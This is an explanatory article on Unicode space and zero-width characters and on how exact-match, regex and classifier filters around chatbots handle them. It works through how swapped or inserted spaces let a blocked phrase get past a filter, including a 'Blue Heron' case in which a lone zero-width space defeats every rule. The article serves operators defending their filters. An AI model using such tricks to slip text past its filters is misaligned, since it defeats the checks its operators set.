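# Unicode space characters and text filters on AI inputs and outputs

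## Spaces, code points and the filters around a language model

Unicode is the international standard for storing text on computers, and nearly all current software uses it. The standard assigns every character a number, its code point, which programmers write in base sixteen after the prefix "U+". The letter k has the code point U+006B, and the space bar on a keyboard produces U+0020. Unicode also contains sixteen other space characters, many of which look like an ordinary space on a screen, and characters that display nothing at all. A program that compares text code point by code point treats each of these as different from the ordinary space.

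Companies that deploy language models, the programs behind chatbots, often check text on its way in and out. Some checks search for words and phrases from a list. If a listed phrase appears in the text but one of its spaces has an unexpected code point, the check may miss it even though a person can read it plainly. How often disallowed text gets through this way depends on how the filter prepares text before checking it and on how the model interprets the altered text.

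### Characters and their shapes

*General Structure*, the chapter of the Unicode Standard on its design principles, describes a character as an abstract unit of writing and a glyph as a shape on screen or paper. Code points exist only in memory, on disk or in transmission. To display text, a program maps the stored code points to glyphs from a font. The Unicode Consortium leaves the shapes to font makers, so two code points can look the same. For example, the Latin letter a and the Cyrillic letter а look alike in most fonts, but Unicode gives them separate code points because they belong to different scripts.

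With spaces the resemblance can be complete, since the glyph of a space has no ink, only a width. Take the measurement "10 km", typed once with the space bar and once with a no-break space, a character that typesetters use to keep a number and its unit on the same line:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an ordinary space | U+0031 | U+0030 | U+0020 | U+006B | U+006D |
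| With a no-break space | U+0031 | U+0030 | U+00A0 | U+006B | U+006D |

A program that compares the two strings finds matching numbers in the first two positions. In the third, it finds 32 in one string and 160 in the other (U+0020 and U+00A0 in decimal), so it reports that the strings differ. The program is working correctly, and so is the font when it draws both strings as the same five-character measurement.

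The Unicode Consortium lists rendering and comparison as separate text processes and concedes that no encoding can serve all such processes equally well. Its example is that giving capital and small letters separate codes makes text easier to display but harder to compare. A search program that should find "Fox" when someone types "fox" needs an extra step to treat the two as equal. Spaces need a similar step, called normalization, which replaces equivalent characters with the same code point before the comparison. Unicode's formal rules for equivalence do not cover every character that a reader would see as a space or fail to notice.

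### Four spaces and what typesetters use them for

The Unicode Consortium lists seventeen space characters, including the ordinary space, and most of them differ mainly in width. Several reproduce the fixed-width spaces of metal type. Three of the seventeen come up repeatedly in discussions of text filters, along with a zero-width character that has "space" in its name.

| Code point | Name | Width | Main use |
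|---|---|---|---|
| U+00A0 | No-break space | Same as the ordinary space | Keeping two words on one line |
| U+202F | Narrow no-break space | Narrower than the no-break space | Spacing around French punctuation |
| U+2007 | Figure space | One digit | Lining up numbers in tables |
| U+200B | Zero-width space | None | Marking possible breaks in scripts without visible word spacing |

Of these, the no-break space is the closest match for the ordinary one. Software can normally start a new line at an ordinary space, but not at a no-break space. Microsoft's *Character design standards*, guidelines for font designers, gives the example of "Monotype's Arial", two words that an author might want to keep together at the end of a line. Microsoft asks designers to give the two spaces equal widths, but warns that some fonts wrongly make the no-break space as wide as a digit. A careful reader might notice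 the difference in such a font. An editor can check by turning on formatting marks in a word processor, which show an ordinary space as a dot and a no-break space as a small circle, according to *Navigating Spaces in Manuscripts and Beyond* (2021), an article on CMOS Shop Talk, the blog of the *Chicago Manual of Style*.

French typographers call the narrow no-break space an *espace fine insécable*. The Unicode Consortium also recommended it for Mongolian text until version 16.0 of the standard, when it switched to another character. The figure space is as wide as a digit, so it can fill an empty place in a column of numbers and keep the other digits aligned.

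The Unicode Consortium puts the zero-width space in a different class, the format controls, which affect the handling of neighbouring text and have no glyphs of their own. In Thai, Myanmar, Khmer and Japanese, which have no visible spaces between words, a writer can use the zero-width space to tell software where a word ends or a line may break. *Special Areas and Format Characters*, the Consortium's chapter on such controls, cautions against taking "zero width" too literally, because a program that justifies text may add letter spacing on either side of the character.

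All four characters therefore appear in legitimate text. A French web page may contain dozens of no-break spaces that its author never thought about, and a passage of Khmer may contain zero-width spaces between words. The presence of these characters in a prompt is weak evidence of an attempt to deceive, and a filter that rejected every text containing them would block a lot of ordinary writing.

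### Where the filters sit

A filter can examine text at several points in an application. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes the options in NeMo Guardrails, a software library for adding such checks. Input rails check the user's text before the model receives it. Retrieval rails check documents, or parts of them, that the application fetches to help the model answer. Output rails check the model's response before the user sees it. The library also has rails for the course of a conversation and for the model's use of outside tools, but NVIDIA describes input and output rails as the most common.

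Retrieved documents need checking because of prompt injection, in which text gets a model to follow instructions that its operator or user did not intend. According to the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, this happens because many of these systems process instructions and data together, so a model may mistake a sentence in a document for a command. Prompt injection can be direct, where an attacker types the instructions into the chat, or indirect, where the attacker hides them in a web page, document, email or support ticket that the model will later read. With indirect injection, the user may be innocent and may look at the same page without seeing anything odd.

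Not every application checks all of this text. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the overview of the filters in Amazon's cloud service for language models, says developers can have the filters evaluate only the user's input and leave out search results, system instructions and earlier conversation. Bedrock's filter for personal information also does not evaluate the results that outside tools return to the model, according to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*. Text that no filter checks will reach the model whatever spaces it contains. A report that a model obeyed hidden instructions on a web page is therefore evidence of filter evasion only if a filter had checked that page.

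### Exact match, patterns and classifiers

The filters work in three main ways. An exact-match filter blocks text only when it contains a listed string, code point for code point. A pattern filter searches with a regular expression, a formula that describes a set of strings, such as "three digits, a space, three digits". A guard classifier is a trained model that labels a prompt or response as allowed or disallowed without needing a list of forbidden strings.

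The large cloud companies offer exact-match filters for current AI systems. The word filters described in AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* let an operator block profanity, competitors' names or any other chosen terms in prompts and model responses. AWS describes the method as "exact match", and the operator can add up to 10,000 items, each a word or a phrase of up to three words. AWS provides the profanity list and updates it continually. Operators can also set the filter to report a match without blocking it.

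Microsoft offers something similar for the OpenAI models on Azure, its cloud platform. Operators mark each item on a blocklist as an exact match or a regular expression, and apply the list to prompts or to the model's answers. A list can hold up to 10,000 terms of up to 1,000 characters each. A blocked term in a prompt produces an error. If the term is in an answer, the answer stops when the filter finds it.

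The effect of an altered space depends partly on which terms the operator has listed. A single word such as "pizza" contains no spaces, so replacing the spaces elsewhere in a prompt should make no difference to a filter that searches for those five letters. It could make a difference if the filter first splits the prompt into words at ordinary spaces and then compares whole words. A three-word phrase contains two spaces, and under strict comparison changing either one would prevent a match.

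Pattern filters have the same problem, though it is less obvious. AWS lets operators write regular expressions for things like serial numbers and booking IDs, and runs them alongside a machine-learning detector for personal information. Many such numbers contain spaces. AWS notes that the British National Health Service number has spaces after its third and sixth digits. If an operator wrote a pattern for that format using ordinary spaces, it would miss a patient's number copied from a letter typeset with no-break spaces to keep the digits on one line, even though nobody had tried to evade the filter. A pattern that accepts any whitespace might catch the number, depending on which characters the matching software treats as whitespace.

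Microsoft's *Quickstart* for blocklists in Azure AI Content Safety, a separate moderation service, includes a sample pattern that matches the digit 1 in place of the letter i and the sign @ in place of the letter a. The pattern lists each variant explicitly, which suggests that operators should not count on the service to recognise look-alike characters. However, one sample about visible letters and signs is weak evidence of how the service handles spaces.

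Guard classifiers usually work alongside the lists. The same Microsoft service checks a text against a blocklist and rates it for hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence in a single request. Bedrock's classifiers cover similar categories, and AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* explains that the operator chooses a filter strength for each, separately for prompts and responses. AWS's *Create your guardrail* describes a further category for attacks on the model itself, including prompt injections and attempts to override its safety rules. A classifier may still catch a phrase that the word list misses, so testing the list alone can make the whole system seem weaker than it is.

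The documentation establishes that Bedrock word filters and Azure OpenAI blocklists use exact matching, but not whether a no-break space would defeat them. A service could convert every unusual space to U+0020 before making an exact comparison. AWS and Microsoft do not mention normalization in their instructions for these filters. They also do not say whether "Pizza" matches "pizza", a question likely to affect far more operators. An operator would have to test each service to find out what it does to the text before comparing it.

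### Substitution and insertion

There are two ways to alter the spacing of a text without obviously changing how it looks. Space substitution replaces an ordinary space with another character that also shows as a gap. Invisible insertion adds a character with no visible width inside a word or between words. The no-break version of "10 km" above is a substitution, and it still has five code points. Adding a zero-width space between the k and the m would be an insertion and bring the total to six.

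Testing a filter or a model on insertions does not necessarily show how it would handle substitutions, or the reverse. An insertion can split a word such as "pizza", so that software no longer finds its letters side by side, while a substitution changes only the characters between words. The two also need different fixes. A cleaning program that deletes format controls will remove a zero-width space but leave a no-break space in place. Converting all seventeen of Unicode's space characters to U+0020 will replace the no-break space but leave the zero-width space, which is not one of the seventeen.

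### What counts as a successful evasion

A text altered to evade a filter on a language model's input works only if the filter misses it and the model still reads it as the writer intended. Before the model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into numbered units. An unusual space can produce different units from an ordinary one, and the model may not be able to interpret them.

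Researchers often report an evasion rate, the share of disallowed samples that a filter labels as allowed after someone has altered them. This rate does not measure whether the model still reads the altered samples as intended. If *E* is the evasion rate and *R* is the share of the missed samples that the model still reads as intended, the share of all samples that succeed is *E* × *R*. For example, if a filter misses 40 of 100 altered prompts and the model understands 30 of those 40, *E* is 0.4, *R* is 0.75, and 30 percent of the attempts succeed.

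*R* has to be measured on the prompts that the filter missed. A guard classifier is often a language model itself, and the alterations that confuse it most may also confuse the model it protects. Multiplying an evasion rate from one study by a comprehension rate from another, measured on different prompts, can therefore give too high a figure.

After a filter checks a model's output, a person or another program reads it. A person will usually not notice a no-break space if the font gives it the expected width. A program that runs the model's answer as code, or looks up a name from it in a database, can fail on a space it does not recognise. Unlike in input, the model itself writes any unusual spaces in its output, either because a user asked for them or because it tends to produce them.

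## What the Unicode and pattern-matching rules predict

AWS and Microsoft do not document how their filters treat unusual spaces, but anyone who knows which steps a filter performs can predict the result. The Unicode Consortium publishes every character's properties and the exact normalization procedure, and each programming language defines which characters its patterns accept as whitespace. Under these rules, a no-break space does not match an ordinary space in a plain comparison. NFC, the normalization form that web standards recommend, leaves it unchanged, while the stronger NFKC converts it to an ordinary space. Neither form changes the zero-width space, so a filter has to delete it or look for it by its code point.

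### Five characters in the Unicode Character Database

The Unicode Character Database is a set of data files that record the properties of every character in the standard. Annex 44, the guide to these files, describes two properties that matter for spaces (Whistler, 2026). The general category puts each code point into one broad class, such as capital letters or currency signs. The class Zs holds space characters "of various non-zero widths", and Cf holds format controls. White_Space is a separate yes-or-no property that marks the characters programming languages should treat as white space when parsing text, so it covers tabs and line breaks as well as spaces.

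The table gives both properties for the ordinary space and the four characters from the previous section, along with what happens to each under three kinds of normalization.

| Code point | Name | General category | White_Space | NFC | NFKC | NFKC_Casefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U+0020 | Space | Zs | Yes | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| U+00A0 | No-break space | Zs | Yes | Unchanged | U+0020 | U+0020 |
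| U+2007 | Figure space | Zs | Yes | Unchanged | U+0020 | U+0020 |
| U+202F | Narrow no-break space | Zs | Yes | Unchanged | U+0020 | U+0020 |
| U+200B | Zero-width space | Cf | No | Unchanged | Unchanged | Deleted |

The Unicode Consortium's *chart Separator Space* includes the first four characters but not the zero-width space (U+200B). The White_Space column matches the data in working software. In Rust's regular-expression library, regex_syntax's *perl_space.rs* reproduces the White_Space list from Unicode 16.0, which has the same four characters and omits U+200B. Servo's *Function white_space*, a programming documentation page hosted by a browser-engine project, includes a test program that passes only if the set contains the no-break space and excludes the zero-width space.

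The full White_Space list has 25 code points: Unicode's seventeen space characters, the two line and paragraph separators, and six control characters such as tab and newline. *Class UnicodeWhitespace*, from the documentation of the language-processing library Apache OpenNLP, separately lists six zero-width and other format characters that programmers commonly mistake for whitespace.

The normalization columns come from a different part of the database, its main file, which gives each character one line of entries separated by semicolons. glibc's *making the wide character properties Unicode compatible* (2000), a message to the developers of a widely used C library, quotes the line for the no-break space. The third entry is the category, Zs, and the sixth is `<noBreak> 0020`, which means that the character is a no-break version of U+0020. The figure space and the narrow no-break space have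 the same sixth entry. The zero-width space's sixth entry is empty, and Whistler explains that a character with an empty sixth entry maps to itself.

Software does not necessarily follow a published property. The message reported a bug in the library's functions, which in 2000 did not count the no-break space, the euro sign or any letter of the Syriac script as printable.

### Why the zero-width space is a format character

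Whistler recounts that the Unicode Consortium first put the zero-width space in Zs with the others, and later moved it to Cf because it controls line breaks, "to clearly distinguish it from space characters". The change came with version 4.0.1 of the standard, in 2004. The character kept its name because the Consortium never changes a published name, even a misleading one.

Engineers who had to compare text already made the distinction. RFC 4518, a 2006 internet standard, sets out how directory services, which store information such as staff names and email addresses, should prepare text before searching it. It relies on Unicode 3.2, which predates the move and still officially classed the zero-width space as a separator. A source-code file at the University of Waterloo contains the standard's rules for spaces, which delete the zero-width space and convert "all other" separators to U+0020,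 the ordinary space. Converting the zero-width space as well would have put a gap where readers saw none.

The Unicode Consortium also reclassified U+180E, the Mongolian vowel separator, from a space to a format control in version 6.3, so the list in regex_syntax does not include it. Safari Books Online's *Other general properties*, a book chapter that reproduces an older version of the database, lists it as a space with the White_Space property. Two programs built on different versions of Unicode can therefore differ on whether a character is whitespace, even if neither contains a mistake.

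Normalization results are much more stable. Under a policy that has applied since Unicode 4.1, a string normalizes to the same result in any two versions that include all its characters. All five characters in the table are older than that policy. A future version could in principle change their category or White_Space entries, but not their NFC or NFKC entries.

### NFC and NFKC

Normalization uses a formal definition of when two strings are equivalent. *Unicode Normalization Forms* (Whistler, 2026), Annex 15 of the standard, distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent strings represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave the same. For example, Ç can be one code point or an ordinary C followed by a code point for the cedilla. Compatibility equivalence is weaker, because the strings represent the same abstract character but may differ in appearance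 or behaviour, as a superscript 9 differs from an ordinary 9. Whistler lists the no-break space and the ordinary space as compatibility equivalents because they behave differently at the end of a line.

To convert text to NFC (Normalization Form C), a program first breaks each character that has a canonical mapping in the Unicode database into its parts. It then puts accents and other combining marks into a fixed order and recombines the parts into single characters where it can. NFKC follows the same steps but also uses the compatibility mappings when breaking characters up.

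The NFC column of the table follows from guarantees in Annex 15. No normalization form changes text made up only of ASCII characters (code points up to U+007F), which include the ordinary space. NFC also does not change text that uses only code points up to U+00FF, which include the no-break space at U+00A0. The figure space and the narrow no-break space have higher code points, but both have compatibility mappings, and NFC never removes a character that has one. The zero-width space has no mapping, so NFC does not change it either.

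NFC is the normalization form that programs are most likely to apply. The World Wide Web Consortium recommends it for all web content, and most text is already in that form. Because NFC leaves no-break spaces unchanged, every one of them may still reach the filter even when a developer correctly reports that an application normalizes its Unicode text.

Unicode has sixteen space characters besides the ordinary space, and NFKC replaces fifteen of them with U+0020, including the three no-break characters in the table. The exception is the Ogham space mark, used in early medieval Irish inscriptions, which has no mapping. Many fonts draw it as a line, so a reader would be unlikely to mistake it for a blank.

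NFKC leaves the zero-width space in place because none of its steps can remove it. According to Whistler, a decomposition mapping consists of one or more code points, so decomposing a character always leaves at least one. The zero-width space also has no visible equivalent to replace it. Reordering marks does not delete any of them. Recombining merges certain pairs, such as a letter and its accent, but the zero-width space does not belong to any such pair.

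### NFKC_Casefold

In version 5.2 of the standard, the Unicode Consortium added a mapping called NFKC_Casefold. It makes the same replacements as NFKC, but it also applies case folding, which turns capital letters into small ones for comparison, and deletes characters that software can normally ignore when it displays text. Whistler gives the example of the soft hyphen, which marks a place where a word may break across lines. NFKC_Casefold maps both the soft hyphen and the zero-width space to an empty string.

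Some format characters are visible, so deleting them would change what a reader sees. A message on Sourceware, a site that hosts free-software projects, quotes a passage of the Unicode Standard on format characters that programs should not ignore when displaying text. These include signs that extend across the digits after them, as in some Arabic notation.

NFKC_Casefold also deletes invisible characters that some text needs. These include the zero-width non-joiner, which Persian spelling uses to keep certain letters apart within a word, and the zero-width joiner, which joins the component emoji in many family and profession emoji. Whistler describes the mapping as a tool for comparing identifiers, such as usernames or variable names, where these losses matter less than in ordinary writing.

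Even plain NFKC can change the meaning of a text, and Whistler warns that programs must not apply it "blindly" to arbitrary text. For example, NFKC replaces the single character ¼ with the digit 1, a fraction slash and the digit 4, so "1¼ cups", written without a space, becomes "11⁄4 cups". The Unicode Consortium defines a fraction as any run of digits, then the slash, then more digits, so software that follows this definition will display eleven quarters. The Consortium advises writers to put a separator, such as a narrow no-break space, between a whole number and a fraction. NFKC would turn that separator into an ordinary space, which still keeps the two numbers apart.

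NFKC can also create spaces. It turns the macron at U+00AF, a standalone bar, into an ordinary space followed by a combining bar. A filter that splits text at spaces would then split it where the original had a symbol. For these reasons, it may be better for a filter to normalize a temporary copy of the text. Whether the model should then receive the copy or the original is a separate decision.

### Whitespace in regular expressions

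An operator who uses a pattern filter can loosen the pattern instead of changing the text. In most programming languages, `\s` in a regular expression matches one whitespace character, but which characters count as whitespace varies by language.

| Language | Matches U+00A0, U+2007 and U+202F by default | Matches U+200B | Effect of a Unicode option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python 3 | Yes, in text strings | No | On by default; the ASCII flag removes all three |
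| JavaScript | Yes | No | The `u` flag does not change `\s` |
| Java | No | No | The UNICODE_CHARACTER_CLASS flag adds all three |
| Go | No | No | No such option; the pattern can add the class `\p{Zs}` |

Java's whitespace class matches six characters by default: the ordinary space, tab, newline, carriage return, form feed and vertical tab. Go's matches all of these except the vertical tab. Both sets date from a time when most text was ASCII, and they have the advantage of not changing with the Unicode version. Python 3 uses Unicode's definition when searching text, but the same six characters as Java when searching raw bytes, such as a file or network message that has not been decoded.

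JavaScript comes closest to matching an invisible character because its `\s` includes U+FEFF, the zero-width no-break space, which many programs write at the start of a file to mark its text encoding. JavaScript's `\s` does not match U+200B, the zero-width space, though a developer who knew it matched U+FEFF might reasonably expect it to. No Unicode option in any of the four languages makes `\s` match the zero-width space, because these options follow the White_Space property or the general category, and neither classifies the zero-width space as a space.

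Java also has built-in functions that test for whitespace. According to Apache OpenNLP, `Character.isWhitespace` rejects the no-break spaces, while `Character.isSpaceChar` rejects tabs and line breaks. Because neither function agrees with Unicode, the library's developers built their own table of the 25 White_Space characters. A Java application may therefore treat a no-break space as whitespace when it splits a prompt into words, but not when it runs a pattern on the same prompt.

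In Python and JavaScript, a pattern for British NHS numbers that uses `\s` for the gaps would match a number typeset with no-break spaces, but in Java and Go it would miss that number under the default settings.

### "Blue Heron" under each rule

Suppose a company wants to keep the name of an unreleased product, "Blue Heron", out of its chatbot's answers, and adds the name to an exact-match filter. The entry has ten code points. An answer might separate the two words with an ordinary space, a no-break space, an ordinary space followed by a zero-width space, or a zero-width space alone. All four versions begin with "Blue", so the table starts at the "e".

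| Version | Fourth | Fifth | Sixth | Seventh | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter entry | U+0065 (e) | U+0020 | U+0048 (H) | U+0065 (e) | 10 |
| Ordinary space | U+0065 (e) | U+0020 | U+0048 (H) | U+0065 (e) | 10 |
| No-break space | U+0065 (e) | U+00A0 | U+0048 (H) | U+0065 (e) | 10 |
| Ordinary and zero-width space | U+0065 (e) | U+0020 | U+200B | U+0048 (H) | 11 |
| Zero-width space alone | U+0065 (e) | U+200B | U+0048 (H) | U+0065 (e) | 10 |

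The filter compares the entry with each version from left to right. With the ordinary space, all ten code points match and the filter blocks the answer. With the no-break space or the zero-width space alone, the comparison fails at the fifth position. With an ordinary space followed by a zero-width space, it fails at the sixth, where the entry has an H and the text has U+200B.

The first three versions should look much the same on a screen if the font gives the no-break space its usual width. The last one appears as "BlueHeron", so a reader could see that the gap is missing.

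If the company replaces the entry with the pattern `Blue\sHeron`, the filter blocks the second version in Python and JavaScript, where `\s` matches the no-break space. In Java, it blocks that version only if the programmer has set the flag, and in Go only if the programmer has added the class `\p{Zs}` to the pattern. The version with both spaces still gets through in every language, because `\s` matches the ordinary space but the next character is the zero-width space instead of the H that the pattern requires. Using `\s+`, which matches one or more whitespace characters in a row, makes no difference because U+200B, the zero-width space, is not whitespace. To block this version, the operator would have to add U+200B to the pattern by its code point.

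Normalization gives similar results by another route. The last table assumes that the filter normalizes both its entry and the answer before comparing them.

| Rule | Ordinary space | No-break space | Ordinary and zero-width space | Zero-width space alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact comparison | Match | No match | No match | No match |
| `\s` limited to ASCII | Match | No match | No match | No match |
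| `\s` with Unicode rules | Match | Match | No match | No match |
| NFC | Match | No match | No match | No match |
| NFKC | Match | Match | No match | No match |
| NFKC_Casefold | Match | Match | Match | No match |

A filter that uses NFKC_Casefold must normalize its entry as well as the text, because NFKC_Casefold turns the name into "blue heron". If the filter folded the answer but kept its entry as "Blue Heron", the capital B would never match and the filter would miss even the ordinary version. If *N* is the chosen normalization, *e* the entry and *t* the text, the filter should look for *N*(*e*) inside *N*(*t*). Whistler states the underlying guarantee for NFKC, which is that NFKC(*x*) = NFKC(*y*) if the strings *x* and *y* are compatibility equivalents.

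The zero-width space alone defeats all six rules because deleting it joins the two words. NFKC_Casefold turns that version into "blueheron", which lacks the space in the entry. Replacing the zero-width space with an ordinary space would fix this case, but if the character stood inside the second word, the replacement would produce "Blue He ron", whereas deletion would restore the name. No fixed replacement for U+200B works in both positions. A filter could compare two cleaned copies, one with the character deleted and one with a space in its place, but this risks more false matches in languages such as Khmer that use zero-width spaces between words.

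Many chatbots display text as the model produces it, and a filter may normalize each piece separately. Whistler notes that joining two normalized strings does not always give a normalized string, because an accent at the start of one piece may combine with a letter at the end of the previous piece. The spaces in the table do not combine with their neighbours, so normalizing them piece by piece gives the same result as normalizing the whole text. The filter still has to join the pieces before it compares, or it will miss a name that begins in one piece and ends in the next.

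### Undocumented filters and trained models

Applying these rules to a commercial product requires knowing its processing steps and their order. Whistler shows that a chain of normalizations has the effect of a compatibility form, such as NFKC, if any step in it is one. If a web server applies NFKC when a message arrives, a strict exact-match filter later receives an ordinary space and blocks the name, though the filter's settings would not explain why. If the server applies NFKC after the filter has run, the name passes the filter with its no-break space, and NFKC then converts it to the string the operator wanted to block.

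Testing a product from outside narrows down how its filter might work but doesn't settle it. A service that blocks the no-break version but misses both zero-width versions could be applying NFKC or using a pattern in which `\s` matches Unicode whitespace. The two methods would differ on other text, such as a name written with superscript digits, which NFKC converts to ordinary digits and `\s` does not affect.

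Guard classifiers are harder to predict because they do not search for a fixed string. If a product applies NFKC before its classifier, text with a no-break space becomes identical to the same text with an ordinary space, so the classifier has no basis for labelling them differently. Without that step, the classifier receives two different inputs, and whether it gives them the same label depends on how its tokenizer divides them and what it learned in training. No property in the Unicode Character Database determines the result.

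## How alike the characters look and whether they survive copying

The rules for matching and normalization matter only if the unusual character reaches the filter, and browsers, office programs and databases often replace or delete such characters first. Not all of these characters look identical to an ordinary space. The no-break space should have the same width as an ordinary space, but common software often converts it. Some narrower spaces survive better but are easier to see in certain fonts. Zero-width characters survive well on websites but poorly in PDFs. Evidence on what readers notice is weak because researchers have relied on published widths and computer rendering instead of testing people.

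### Widths in different fonts

Typographers measure spaces in ems. One em equals the type size, so an em is 12 points wide in 12-point text. Microsoft advises font designers to make the ordinary space about a quarter of an em in an average font and a third in a wide one, with limits of a fifth and a half. The thin space, which scientific publishers often put between a number and its unit, should be a fifth of an em. The table compares the thin space with the ordinary space in three common fonts at 12 points.

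| Font | Ordinary space | Thin space at a fifth of an em | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times New Roman | 3.0 points | 2.4 points | 20% narrower |
| Tahoma | 3.75 points | 2.4 points | 36% narrower |
| Verdana | 4.2 points | 2.4 points | 43% narrower |

In Times New Roman, a thin space is about 0.2 millimetres narrower than an ordinary space, which a reader could easily miss. In Verdana the difference is about 0.6 millimetres, and a line with several thin spaces would probably look cramped. Whether a reader notices the thin spaces can therefore depend on the font a program uses.

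A program that justifies text stretches the ordinary spaces in each line but leaves most fixed-width spaces as they are, so the fixed-width ones may stand out. In a monospaced font, which programmers use for code and logs, every character normally has the same width, so even the figure space, usually much wider than an ordinary space, can look the same as one.

### The Innamark comparison

In *Innamark*, Hellmeier, Norkowski and colleagues (2025) compared all seventeen of Unicode's visible-width spaces. They wanted to hide a watermark, a signal that identifies where a text came from, by replacing ordinary spaces with similar ones. The replacements had to go unnoticed by readers and survive in everyday software, so the researchers tested each space in plain text files, Word documents, PDFs made with Word, emails and Microsoft Teams chats, on Windows, Ubuntu and macOS.

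| Character | Judged noticeable | Text file | Word | PDF | Email | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-break space | No | Survives | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Figure space | Yes | Survives | Survives | Depends on viewer | Survives | Survives |
| Narrow no-break space | No | Survives | Survives | Depends on viewer | Survives | Survives |

Only five of the sixteen unusual spaces met both requirements. The narrow no-break space was one of them.

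Hellmeier and colleagues based their judgements about visibility on the nominal width of each space, not on what readers noticed. They took the widths from a reference page that J. Korpela published in 2002 and compared them with an ordinary space of about a quarter of an em. They counted widths between a fifth and a third of an em as not noticeable, and a sixth or a half of an em as possibly noticeable. However, their results mark the en space, which is half an em wide, as plainly noticeable.

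This method works for a typical font but less well for others. Verdana's ordinary space is 0.35 em wide, which is outside the range that Hellmeier and colleagues treat as looking like an ordinary space. The narrow no-break space has no fixed width. Microsoft's standard setting for a French thin space, which has much the same use, is an eighth of an em. At that width, a narrow no-break space would be half as wide as the ordinary space in Times New Roman. The result for the figure space is more likely to hold across fonts, since digits in many fonts are about half an em wide, roughly twice the width of the usual space.

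Hellmeier and colleagues also compared their watermark with nine other methods of hiding information in text, using a million Wikipedia articles. They measured invisibility by string similarity, character count and file size, and manually checked how the caret, the blinking line that marks the typing position, moved through the text. The caret appears to stick at a zero-width character because moving past it takes an extra press of the arrow key. All seven methods that add characters failed this check, while the three that only swap one character for another passed. Someone editing a text could therefore discover an invisible insertion by accident, though few people read a prompt or a web page by moving through it with the arrow keys.

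### Copying out of browsers and office programs

Hellmeier and colleagues do not explain why the no-break space failed in four of the five formats. The Word result is surprising because Word supports the character. CMOS Shop Talk describes its behaviour as reliable across applications, but this refers to keeping words together on a line. The loss may occur when someone copies the text out of the program, since Hellmeier and colleagues copied and pasted text in their tests of whole watermarks.

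When a person copies part of a web page, the browser can put two versions on the clipboard, one with HTML formatting and one in plain text. Sivonen (2022) reported to the World Wide Web Consortium's clipboard project that the engines behind Firefox, Safari and Chrome all keep no-break spaces in the HTML version and replace them with ordinary spaces in the plain-text version. A no-break space may therefore survive a paste into a word processor but become an ordinary space in a plain-text chat box.

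HTML normally displays several spaces in a row as one. In a bug report, mitz (2016), a developer of WebKit, Safari's engine, explained that editable fields use no-break spaces to prevent this and should turn them back into ordinary spaces on copying. Someone who types two spaces in a web form may create a no-break space without knowing it.

In the Firefox bug report *Preserve non-breaking spaces when copying HTML content*, kemenaran asked Mozilla to stop converting no-break spaces to ordinary spaces. Firefox 107 began to keep some of them, which could cause problems on pages that used them for indentation, according to the release note quoted on Mozilla Support. In a comment in Firefox's test code, Mozilla's developers write that copying ought to preserve no-break spaces, but that Firefox still replaces them in ordinary page text to match other browsers. Thunderbird also converted every no-break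 space typed into a message, according to a report from an account named mozilla. Its developers fixed the problem in version 56. A result such as "lost in email" may therefore hold only for the programs and versions that the researchers used.

Whether unusual spaces survive copying from a PDF depends on the viewer. Hellmeier and colleagues found that Adobe Acrobat Reader replaced some of them with ordinary spaces, while PDF24 Reader kept them. Changing a text's font, size or colour does not alter its code points. Retyping the text removes every unusual space, because the typist presses the space bar.

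### Unusual spaces in biomedical abstracts

Text also passes between programs without anyone copying it by hand. Czuma (2026, *Invisible to humans, visible to machines*) measured what happens to unusual characters when software downloads the abstracts of scientific papers. He drew a random sample of 4,000 English-language research articles published in 2024 from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, and compared each abstract in the archive's files with the version that four databases supplied to other programs. He registered the list of characters and the rules for judging results before collecting the data, so he could not choose them to fit what he found.

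Czuma looked for no-break, thin, hair and narrow no-break spaces in the 4,000 abstracts and found at least one in 1,086 of them (27.2 percent). Thin spaces appeared in 17 percent of the abstracts and no-break spaces in 15 percent. A filter that rejected any text containing one of these four characters would have blocked all 1,086 abstracts.

The databases handled these characters very differently. The table shows, for each kind of character, the share of abstracts that kept at least one. It excludes papers for which a database supplied no abstract.

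| Database | Any special space | Thin space | No-break space |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 97.8% | 98.6% | 95.9% |
| Crossref | 98.6% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Semantic Scholar | 59.6% | 93.8% | 8.4% |
| OpenAlex | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAlex loses the original spaces because it stores each abstract as an inverted index, a list of words with the positions where each one occurs. The index does not record the characters between words, so any program that rebuilds the abstract, including Czuma's, has to supply the spaces itself. Czuma also checked the raw index and found no special spaces. He did not track zero-width characters, which might survive if the index stored them as part of a word.

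PubMed kept nearly all the special spaces but replaced dashes and curly quotation marks with plain keyboard characters in all but 0.6 percent of the abstracts that had them. An operator therefore cannot assume that a document with plain quotation marks also has plain spaces.

Suppose an AI research assistant fetches abstracts from these databases, and an exact-match filter checks them for a two-word phrase written with an ordinary space. If the publisher used a no-break space in the phrase, the filter would usually miss it in PubMed's copy but find it in OpenAlex's.

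Czuma's figures cover one year of open-access biomedical papers, and he queried the databases on a single day in June 2026. Publishers may also have changed the authors' spaces before the articles reached the archive. He counted an abstract as preserved if at least one space character survived, so the high percentages for PubMed and Crossref may include abstracts that lost some of their spaces. This does not affect the figure of zero for OpenAlex, where none survived.

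### Zero-width and other invisible characters

Characters with no width avoid the problem of matching widths, but some programs make them visible. Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, examined 235 control and format characters as possible marks for copyrighted text. They displayed each one in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and kept the 130 that showed no symbol and did not disturb the layout. They caution that some of these may still produce a visible symbol or gap in certain browsers and editors.

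The researchers then found that all 130 survived when they copied text from pages on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub. Reddit and LinkedIn wrote many of them as escape codes in the page's source, which a program can convert back. Far fewer survived the creation of a PDF. With one font, 20 survived and stayed invisible, and with another only 2 did. Of those 20, all survived copying from Gmail's viewer, 19 from Chrome's, 6 from Acrobat Reader's and none from Firefox's.

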